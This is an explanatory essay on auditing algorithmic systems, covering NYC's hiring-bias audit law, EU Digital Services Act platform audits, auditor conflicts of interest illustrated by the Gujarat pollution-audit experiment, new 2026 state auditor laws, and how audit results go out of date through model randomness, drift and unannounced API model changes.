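The department reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

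The 17 potential violations are unproven, and one company may account for several. The department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union that listed employers with posted audits, so the sample included only companies that had accepted that the law applied to them and acted on it. The comparison shows that the department missed problems in documents it had, but it can't show how many employers should have posted an audit and didn't.

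For those employers, the department relied on complaints, and it received few. The Comptroller's staff made test complaints through the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer. Even with a working helpline, applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know exists, and they may not know because the employer decided it didn't have to tell them.

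The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this isn't very reassuring because it mostly waited for complaints and seldom received them. It had a reasonable excuse, since its commissioner had told the city council that the department wasn't expert in AI or discrimination and that the administration that passed the law gave it no new resources to make up for this (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025). However, DLA Piper notes that the department also didn't use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

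The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. It declined the steps most likely to reach an employer that has posted nothing, which were to look into why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, and investigate all of the Comptroller's 17 leads.

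The city's attitude to enforcement changed in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes a new commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission, and a department with more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's strategy for AI stresses enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. Still, in August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the Comptroller's findings as a current concern for employers. More inspectors can deal with missed violations and lost complaints, but they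 can't fail a tool for a ratio of 0.5 because the law sets no minimum.

### What the EU's platform audits found

Under the DSA, the European Commission designates the services that must have audits, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so a platform can't decide for itself that it is exempt. The list is public, which makes non-compliance easy to spot. By 2025 it included 25 services. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) found that 23 had published a report by December 2025, while the shopping site Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not.

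*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) reports that the DSA requires auditors to examine each platform every year, at the platform's expense, and to reach conclusions with "a reasonable level of assurance". This is the higher of the two levels of assurance that accountants use. The audit opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the rule that any opinion other than "positive" must include specific recommendations and a timetable.

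Overall, 84% of platforms received a negative opinion in the first round and 83% in the second. (Compact's *From regulation to reality* uses a broader count, of adverse and qualified opinions, and gets 18 of 19 platforms in the first round.) These overall opinions are a blunt measure, because one failed obligation is normally enough for a negative. The conclusions on individual obligations look far better:

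| Conclusions on individual obligations | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG, which carries out DSA audits itself, calls this steady improvement, and some of it is probably real. Negative conclusions on manipulative design, for instance, fell from about 26% to 5%. But the shares in each column add up to 100%, so they leave out every obligation on which an auditor reached no conclusion. If a negative conclusion becomes "unable to conclude", the figures improve even if the platform has changed nothing. The second round also included four platforms audited for the first time. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any platform without changing its auditor, which suggests that these numbers can change a lot from year to year.

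Auditors reached negative conclusions most often where the law was most specific. For example, when someone reports illegal content, the platform must promptly tell them what it decided and how to challenge the decision. Auditors can check this by sampling reports and looking for the replies. In the second round of audits, 43% of conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15% in the first.

The duty to reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or public health, is much vaguer. Only 9% of conclusions on it were negative, while 30% were positive and 43% were positive with comments. In the other 17% of cases, auditors reached no conclusion. Negative conclusions were probably rare because auditors had no agreed standard for failing a platform, rather than because platforms were better at protecting elections than at answering complaints.

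Albert (2025) read all 19 first-round reports for *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* and found that auditors mostly checked procedures for managing systemic risks: whether the platform had documented a process and listed a measure for each risk it had identified. For example, a platform must assess the risks of a new feature before launch if the feature is likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer policies on when to do this. They didn't say whether any feature already launched should have been assessed, because that would have required deciding what "critical" means.

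### What the audits say about recommendation algorithms

Two DSA articles deal directly with the algorithms that choose what people see. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors behind their recommendations and to let users adjust them where there are options. Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user.

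In the first round, between 13% and 25% of conclusions on these duties were negative. In the second round, none were negative and 70% to 80% were fully positive. The remaining comments are mostly about explanations that list the factors without making clear how much each one counts. KPMG adds that no platform's internal controls were good enough to rely on alone, so auditors had to do at least some of their own testing.

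An auditor could run a good, simple test of Article 38 by creating two accounts, watching football on one and cooking on the other, switching both to the version without profiling, and comparing what they show. If the football account still gets more football than the other, the switch doesn't work. Audit reports describe their methods inconsistently, so readers often can't tell whether an auditor ran such a test.

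The disappearance of negative conclusions under Articles 27 and 38 is not evidence that the algorithms became safer, because even a perfect result would show only that users have an explanation and a working switch. The vaguer rules on systemic risk cover whether an algorithm pushes teenagers towards videos about self-harm. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) singles out recommendation systems as an area where auditors seemed reluctant to assess risks meaningfully.

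The exception was the first audit of X, formerly Twitter. The consultancy FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithm, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but never gave it to the auditors. X also had a policy of leaving borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people. It counted this purely as a safeguard, but FTI thought it should also have considered the risk of leaving the posts up.

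### When auditors disagree

FTI reached these conclusions while the Commission was investigating X over the same duties. Most other auditors would have withheld a conclusion. EY, Deloitte and KPMG, which did 17 of the first 19 audits, belong to an industry group that advises auditors to do so in many such cases. The group reasons that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received no conclusion on systemic risk because of Commission investigations.

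The group's argument is partly sound, since an auditor should be careful about giving an opinion without evidence that may be important. But an auditor can state what evidence she saw and base a conclusion on it, as FTI did. The Commission also tends to investigate the platforms and duties that worry it most, so under this policy the public gets no audit conclusion where it would probably most want one.

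X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. For the second round it hired BDO, a member of the industry group, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation. FTI's negative conclusions on systemic risk thus dropped out of the second-round figures although X had declined to act on them. (The DSA doesn't require a platform to keep its auditor, and some other EU rules require companies to change auditors periodically.)

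Auditors also treated the same problem differently in their overall opinions. X received a negative overall opinion in the second round because of the number of open investigations, and Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. Readers therefore can't conclude from these results alone that X did worse.

### The case for keeping these laws

Much of this criticism was possible only because the laws made companies publish their audits. The Comptroller's staff could recheck 32 bias audits because employers had posted them, and Albert could compare FTI with BDO because both reports were public. *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025) reports that the European Commission and national regulators used the first year's DSA documents to identify the most common risks. Researchers have also used the audits to compare how platforms handle paid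 posts by influencers, as in DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits*.

The laws have also created paid work for auditors, who had little reason to develop methods before anyone had to hire them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* draws partly on Lam and colleagues' experience of auditing under the New York law, which specified what to calculate but set no standard procedure for the audit. Auditors can also learn bad habits from experience, especially when three firms do most of the audits and agree on when to stay silent.

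Clearer criteria can improve later rounds. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children online, and most companies measure themselves against them in their 2026 reports, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). Snapchat, for instance, added the risks of under-13s getting onto the platform and of criminals recruiting children. Progress is less obvious where there is little guidance. Liberties, a civil rights group, compared the first two sets of reports and found no meaningful change in how platforms describe and address threats to elections and public debate.

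Some of the 2026 reports were still unpublished at the start of December, so it is too early to say whether the share of negative conclusions has fallen again. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI will therefore need a yearly DSA audit of its chatbot, under rules that the EU wrote with search results and social media feeds in mind.

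Clearer criteria still don't make a company comply. In 2026 Pornhub again refused to introduce age checks across its site, arguing that they would threaten adults' privacy and send people to less safe sites. Its auditor, FTI, rejected the argument and found it non-compliant on protecting children for the second year in a row. FTI can't do much more than that, because only regulators can impose fines, and the Commission has to make its own case first. It investigated X for two years before fining it €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules.

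## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

The EU's rules let a platform choose its auditor, pay the fee and hire a different firm the next year, which gives any audit firm that wants repeat business a reason to avoid negative conclusions. X switched from FTI to BDO after FTI reached negative conclusions, though those conclusions may have had nothing to do with the switch.

An auditor in this position can please a client without lying. Suppose the ranking tool's vendor hires an auditor every year. This year 1,000 men and 800 women applied, and the employer shortlisted 200 of the men and 126 of the women. The ratio of the women's shortlisting rate to the men's is 0.79, just below the four-fifths benchmark. But 20 of the men and 40 of the women withdrew before the employer drew up the shortlist. If the auditor leaves them out, which is defensible, the ratio is 0.81. She could honestly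 report either figure, but the vendor is more likely to rehire her if she reports 0.81.

This conflict of interest is a different problem from a lack of skill or access. Training would help an auditor who might get the arithmetic wrong, and a right to see the logs would help one who couldn't do it without them, but neither would affect this auditor's decision about the 60 people who withdrew. The problems can look alike from outside, because an auditor who doesn't know how to search for faults will also find few.

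Independence doesn't guarantee a good audit either. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of NIST, a public agency that tested face recognition software for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. NIST therefore missed that some people were up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much the conflict of interest matters comes from pollution audits of factories. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to hire auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

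The court that set up the system had foreseen the conflict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

These safeguards didn't work. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have been taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it mostly reviewed them as a formality. The plants' owners sued unsuccessfully to end the audits, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

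The experiment covered 473 plants. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
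- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Late in the second year, the engineers also took measurements at plants under the old system. The auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found that 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers', a pattern that careless measurement would be unlikely to produce.

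Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the engineers' readings justified. Under the new system, the gap was about 5 points. Some auditors still understated pollution, since 39% of the auditors' soot and dust readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers'.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems, and these same firms were less likely to report compliance at plants in the new system. Differences in skill between firms can't explain this result, so it is strong evidence that incentives caused much of the false reporting.

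Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the biggest cuts came at the dirtiest plants, where the risk of punishment was greatest. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

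The experiment tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat measurements. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could bribe the auditor it was assigned. And if the fee didn't cover the laboratory costs, a randomly assigned auditor would still be tempted to invent the numbers. Reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence for the bonus, but other things could have changed at the same time.

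### What carries over to AI

Employers in New York and large platforms in the EU hire and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did. The pressure may be weaker where auditors have more to lose from a scandal, and Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. But they also cite similar evidence from credit ratings. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

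Repeat measurement would work well for some AI audits. A second auditor could take the records behind the ranking tool's ratio of 0.81, recalculate it and ask why the first auditor left out 60 people. She should use the same records, because two honest auditors who each drew a new sample of 200 men and 100 women, as in the earlier example, could easily get 0.68 and 0.90 by chance.

A pattern across many audits would be more telling than any single difference. If an auditor's ratios were higher than the checkers' in 18 of 20 audits, chance would be a poor explanation. Honest errors that were equally likely in either direction would make the auditor's ratios higher at least that often only about once in 5,000 times.

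This is much harder when there is no agreed way to measure what is being audited. In Gujarat, auditors and engineers used the same methods to measure the same pollutants. Suppose instead that one team spends two weeks trying to make a model help with a cyberattack and fails, and a second team succeeds. The first team may have been lenient, unlucky or less skilled, and the two results alone aren't enough to tell which. A bonus for agreeing with the second team might also encourage auditors to report whatever they expect others to find. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by a US civil liberties group, notes that building AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remains very difficult.

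Someone also has to act on an honest audit report. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, but New York's hiring law has no penalty for a low ratio.

The leading AI developers also have influence over their evaluators that a central fund wouldn't remove. Brundage and colleagues point out that evaluators need a developer's cooperation to get access to its next model. An evaluator who takes no money from the company may still soften a report to keep that access. For these audits, a right of access would protect evaluators' independence as well as help them test the models.

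### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The auditee no longer pays the auditor directly | The auditee may still choose the auditor |
| Random assignment | Leniency no longer wins clients | The fee must cover the work, and there must be enough qualified auditors |
| Rotation | Auditor and auditee can't form a long relationship | The auditor's next client will also be choosing |
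| Cooling-off periods | Staff can't move straight between the two organisations | The auditor still wants the next contract |
| Public reporting | Outsiders can check and compare audits | Readers may not see the evidence behind a conclusion |
| Accreditation | Auditors must meet a minimum standard | A qualified auditor can still be lenient |
| Inspection of auditors | Inspectors may discover a false report | The inspectors need money, skill and independence |

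Gujarat already had certification and rotation, and its auditors still filed false reports. Those measures are therefore poor substitutes for changing who chooses the auditor and checking the work, though they may be useful additions. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in and around algorithmic auditing. They recommended evaluating and perhaps accrediting auditors, disclosing key findings, and involving the people a system is most likely to harm. Unlike auditors, those people have no contract to lose. For the ranking tool, they would include rejected applicants.

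The Gujarat researchers raised the money for the pooled fees themselves, which isn't a permanent solution. In an appendix on payment, Brundage and colleagues list as possible sources funds run by regulators, levies on the whole industry, and payments from business customers in high-risk sectors or from insurers. They think regulators and insurers deserve particular attention. An insurer that pays for an audit wants an accurate one, because it will lose money if the auditor understates the risk.

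But an insurer cares mainly about losses it might have to cover. A woman whom the ranking tool wrongly rejects will probably never find out why, and so will never make a claim. Insurers can also have other interests. AIUC, which employs two of the paper's many contributors, both insures AI agents and certifies them. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular payment model, because little evidence compares the options, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

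If the auditee keeps paying, an auditor can at least avoid depending on one client. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees as the point where a client becomes too important. That threshold would be hard to apply to auditors of frontier developers, because there are so few developers. An auditor with six equally large clients and no other income would get about 17% of its fees from each.

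Cooling-off periods have a similar problem, because many experts on advanced AI have worked for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors hold no direct stake in the company they audit, while recent employees could do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. That seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the audit report names those people and their interests. It would be less reassuring if the lead auditor couldn't understand their work well enough to challenge it.

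### Cost and expertise

Good audits cost more. Gujarat's new fee was nearly double the old price, and repeating a fifth of the measurements would have added about a fifth to that fee if each repeat cost as much as the original. At those rates, an audit that used to cost $24,000 would cost about $54,000. But the old price was low partly because auditors weren't doing all the work, so it isn't a fair benchmark. A small vendor might still struggle to pay, and Brundage and colleagues worry that some start-ups would give up on launching a product. A levy based on revenue could spread the cost.

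The shortage of experts is a more serious objection to random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, and most of the plants made textiles, so one firm could replace another fairly easily. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of frontier AI. Many of those organisations concentrate on one kind of risk, so random assignment might send experts in biological weapons to examine a model's cybersecurity.

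A regulator could limit the random draw to auditors qualified for the job, but if only two qualified, the developer could still work out whom to please. Random assignment therefore looks more practical for hiring tools, where many firms can calculate a selection ratio. For frontier models, it might be more realistic for a regulator to choose the auditor and have someone else repeat part of the work. Brundage and colleagues also suggest enlarging the pool by training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills.

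### A body to audit the auditors

Someone has to organise the repeat checks and deal with bad auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, to oversee the firms that audit listed companies. An AI version would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine those who do poor work or withdraw their accreditation. It might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access as the first.

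Manheim and colleagues' proposed standards board, by contrast, would mainly keep audit criteria up to date. One organisation could do both jobs, but up-to-date criteria won't reveal that an auditor left out a bad result. Gujarat's regulator already had the power to decertify dishonest auditors, but that power had little effect until someone went back to the plants and took new measurements.

An oversight body could become too close to the companies, the auditors or a government. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues would give outsiders significant representation on its board, fund it from several sources and let more than one government appoint members. These precautions might make it slower to agree, which is a drawback when AI changes within months. Brundage and colleagues suggest setting general goals that last and detailed practices that the body can revise quickly. Until legislators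 create such a body, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence.

### The 2026 state laws

California and Virginia passed laws in 2026 on who may audit AI. Neither state requires random assignment, pooled fees or repeat audits.

California's SB 813 creates a voluntary designation, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria and procedures for designating and suspending these organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. That company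 may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

A ban on paying for a particular result is sensible but limited, because the vendor of the ranking tool could pay its auditor the same fee for a result of 0.79 as for 0.81 and still hire a different auditor next year. The law requires designated organisations to report each year on changes to their funding that bear on their independence, but it doesn't require any AI company to have an audit, or to use a designated auditor if it has one.

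The companion law, AB 1405, requires some auditors to register. The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2029 to set up a public registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered" audit without registering. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so some voluntary audits may not require registration.

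Registered auditors may not:

- audit a company in which they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, although a reasonable audit fee doesn't count as one by itself;
- audit their own work, such as a control they designed;
- negotiate for a job with the company while taking part in its audit;
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the matter under audit.

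An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law omits this ban, so an auditor can start negotiating a job with the company as soon as she finishes her report. Licensed accountants and their firms can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. This makes compliance easier for the large accounting firms, which already do most of the EU's platform audits.

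AB 1405 lets people report misconduct, protects audit staff who do so, and allows the agency to remove an auditor from the registry. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years, which would help an investigator. But the law doesn't require the agency to recheck a sample of audits, and the auditor gives the report to the audited company, with no general duty to publish it. Someone outside the company may therefore have little basis for a complaint until harm has occurred.

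Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes California's arrangement as a licensing process. Registration is less than that, because applicants submit their details, methods and existing credentials but don't have to pass a test of competence. (The third state in the title is Illinois, which requires yearly independent audits of frontier developers.)

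Virginia's HB 797, as introduced, would have had a state agency license verification organisations with help from an advisory board, according to VPAP (2026), a site that tracks Virginia politics. The enacted version, Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only orders a study. The commission must examine whether a framework for these organisations is feasible, including whether there are measurable indicators of risk and what the framework would cost the state. It has to study licensing only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. Licensing also appears in a discussion draft that members of the US House of Representatives released in June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft* (2026).

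### What would make outside assessment useful?

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example of a bad design is New York's hiring law, whose scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much, a problem that changing who pays for the audits wouldn't fix.

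Miranda Bogen, the group's chief technologist, told CIO Dive that safety audits work best when they measure a system against a standard or a defined set of expectations. California's agency must consult companies, auditors, universities and civil society groups, and set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know how the systems work, but their employers would benefit from easy standards. The law doesn't reserve places in the working groups for people harmed by AI systems.

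Earlier versions of SB 813 would have given companies much more protection than the enacted law does. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that one would have let a developer with a certified system defeat a claim for injury or property damage. A later version would have had courts presume that such a developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Either would have made a favourable assessment more valuable to the company while leaving it free to choose and pay the assessor. Under the enacted law, a court may consider an audit that follows the state's standards, but the audit doesn't decide the case.

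## Why do an audit's conclusions go out of date?

An audit report can stop matching the employer's system even if the auditor was honest and independent. The ranking tool passed the four-fifths test in March with a ratio of 0.85. It would have failed in September with a ratio of 0.64, although nobody had edited the software. The March figure is still correct for March, but the employer can no longer use it to predict how the tool will treat this month's applicants.

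A review that ends in a lasting pass or fail relies on three assumptions:

- The same input gives the same output, so one test of a case is enough.
- The system and its setting stay the same, so the result still applies later.
- The criteria anticipated the important failures, so a system that meets them is fit to use.

A sound audit result goes out of date only when the system or its setting changes. An audit can also be flawed from the start, because random outputs make a single test unreliable and the auditor doesn't look for anything the criteria leave out.

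### The same CV can get two scores

Badagi, Sen and colleagues, in *AI Assurance*, a testing guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, describe "same input, same output" as the foundation of ordinary software testing. Language models don't work that way. To write each token (a word or part of a word), the model calculates a number for every possible token, converts the numbers into probabilities, and usually draws one at random. If zᵢ is the number for token i, its probability is

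P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T, the "temperature", controls how random the draw is. Suppose the ranking tool's model has only two plausible scores for a CV, 70 with z = 2 and 60 with z = 1. At a temperature of 1, the CV gets 70 about 73% of the time. At 0.5 it gets 70 about 88% of the time, and close to zero it nearly always does. If the cut-off is 65, the same applicant will reach the shortlist on some runs and miss it on others.

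Even setting the temperature to zero often doesn't solve this, because the z values themselves fluctuate between identical requests, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, and the rest of the batch can slightly alter the arithmetic. Two identical requests may also go to different chips.

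Faults can make the variation much worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes bugs that degraded its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, affecting 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Another could make the same prompt work once and fail the next time. The company's evaluations didn't detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

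An auditor can handle ordinary randomness by repeating the test. If she submits a borderline CV 20 times and it is shortlisted 12 times, she can estimate its chance of being shortlisted at 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39% to 78%. With 120 successes in 200 attempts, the interval narrows to about 53% to 67%. She can then report a rate instead of a pass, and that rate may be just as accurate six months later.

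The auditor needs to spread her attempts out over time because Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to be sent there again. If she had made all 20 attempts in one sitting, she might have reached only the wrong servers, or only the right ones.

### How inputs and outcomes drift

A change in the mix of inputs can change a system's error rate, even if the system treats each input as it always did. Suppose the tool wrongly scores 20% of two-column CVs, because of the faulty text converter, and 2% of all others. In March, 10% of applicants use two columns, so the tool gets 3.8% of scores wrong. A two-column template becomes popular, and by September half the applicants use it, which raises the error rate to 11%.

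The relation between inputs and correct outputs can also change. A well-written cover letter used to be some evidence that an applicant could write. It is weaker evidence once most applicants use a chatbot, but a model with fixed weights will keep scoring it as highly as before. This is harder for an auditor to detect than a new CV template, because she has to know how good the applicants turned out to be. The employer learns that months after hiring them, and never learns it about the people it rejected. Vadlamani and colleagues list such late or missing outcome data among the reasons auditors of deployed systems have to work with uncertainty.

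A system's own decisions can change the data too. Suppose the tool slightly penalises career breaks, so the employer hires fewer people who have had one. When the vendor retrains the model on successful hires, few of them will have had career breaks, and the new version may penalise breaks more heavily. Applicants also react, for instance by copying phrases that seem to score well. For *AI Impermanence* (2025), Brecker, Lins and colleagues interviewed 26 people who build, assess or study AI systems. One gave the example of face recognition software that keeps learning from the faces it scans. If most of them are white, it may get better at recognising white people than people of colour.

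Some drift is sudden. The grocery delivery company Instacart uses a model to predict whether a shop will have an item in stock. In mid-March 2020, customers began stockpiling toilet paper, hand sanitiser and eggs, and Instacart's measure of the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61% (Vanian, 2020, *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*). The company had been training the model on several weeks of data and switched to ten days at most. By June, accuracy had recovered to about 85%.

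Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic* describes a drop of nearly 30% in the ordered items that its shoppers found. The accuracy figure may therefore have fallen partly because shelves were emptier and partly because predictions got worse. Whatever the cause, an audit in February would have given a misleading picture of the service in late March.

Instacart hadn't changed the model before the figure fell, so a rule that requires a new audit only after a substantial change to the system wouldn't have triggered one. Brecker and colleagues criticise EU data protection certificates for relying on such a rule. The certificates can last three years, with yearly checks, if the system doesn't change substantially.

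The property company Zillow lost $304 million and closed its home-buying service in November 2021. Its algorithm had overestimated house prices because the company hadn't adjusted it to a changing market.

### When a model moves to a new hospital

A system's setting also changes when somebody installs it elsewhere. In 2018 Epic, which sells patient-record software, released a model that warns doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

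Researchers usually score such models by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and got 0.65. Results varied between studies from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites an outside study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right.

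The model may not have got worse with age. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) suggests that it transferred poorly between hospitals and that its use of antibiotics as a predictor may have contributed. By the time a doctor orders antibiotics, she may already suspect an infection, so a warning adds little.

Wong and colleagues tested Epic's 2022 replacement for its original sepsis model at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own past patients. The replacement scored 0.82 to 0.92, while the original scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia would need 37. An auditor who approved a threshold of 37 at Emory should not recommend it to Michigan, where it would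 miss more cases. Epic said in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

Other medical models have held up well for years. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* tested how well models could predict deaths among patients admitted to intensive care in Hong Kong's public hospitals in 2018. A model built from 2017 data scored 0.88 for ranking patients by risk, and one built from 2008 data scored 0.85. The scores measure only ranking, so the older model could still have put everyone's risk too high or too low. Even so, its ranking lost less accuracy over ten years than Instacart's predictions lost in a few weeks.

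### Changes nobody tells the customer about

The ranking tool's vendor relies on another company to keep its rented model unchanged. Customers select such a model by name and use it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. An endpoint is a model as served by a particular provider.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They sent the letter "x" and asked for one token, along with the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Because these probabilities fluctuate, they compared each set of 24 readings with the next 24 and flagged a change only if the difference was large and far outside the endpoint's normal variation.

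They found 37 suspected changes in the equivalent of 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 a year at the provider Fireworks and 1.9 at Lambda. All but three affected models with openly published weights, which customers might expect to be especially stable. When the researchers asked providers about some of the earlier changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply.

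These figures don't show how often a change would alter an audit's conclusion. The method can detect a single step of extra training, which might make no practical difference. One of the 37 changes was probably only a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens back into text. The researchers also had no independent record of changes to check their results against, and they could monitor only providers that disclose probabilities.

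In a later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in models using only the models' replies. They searched for prompts on which a model was almost equally likely to produce either of two tokens, since even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight of them. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, although the researchers had chosen cheap endpoints, which may be less stable than others.

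At one of the eight, the provider Together AI had begun sending requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. Together had recorded the switch in its public changelog, but a vendor that didn't read it could have kept requesting the old model by name without realising that the replies came from a new one.

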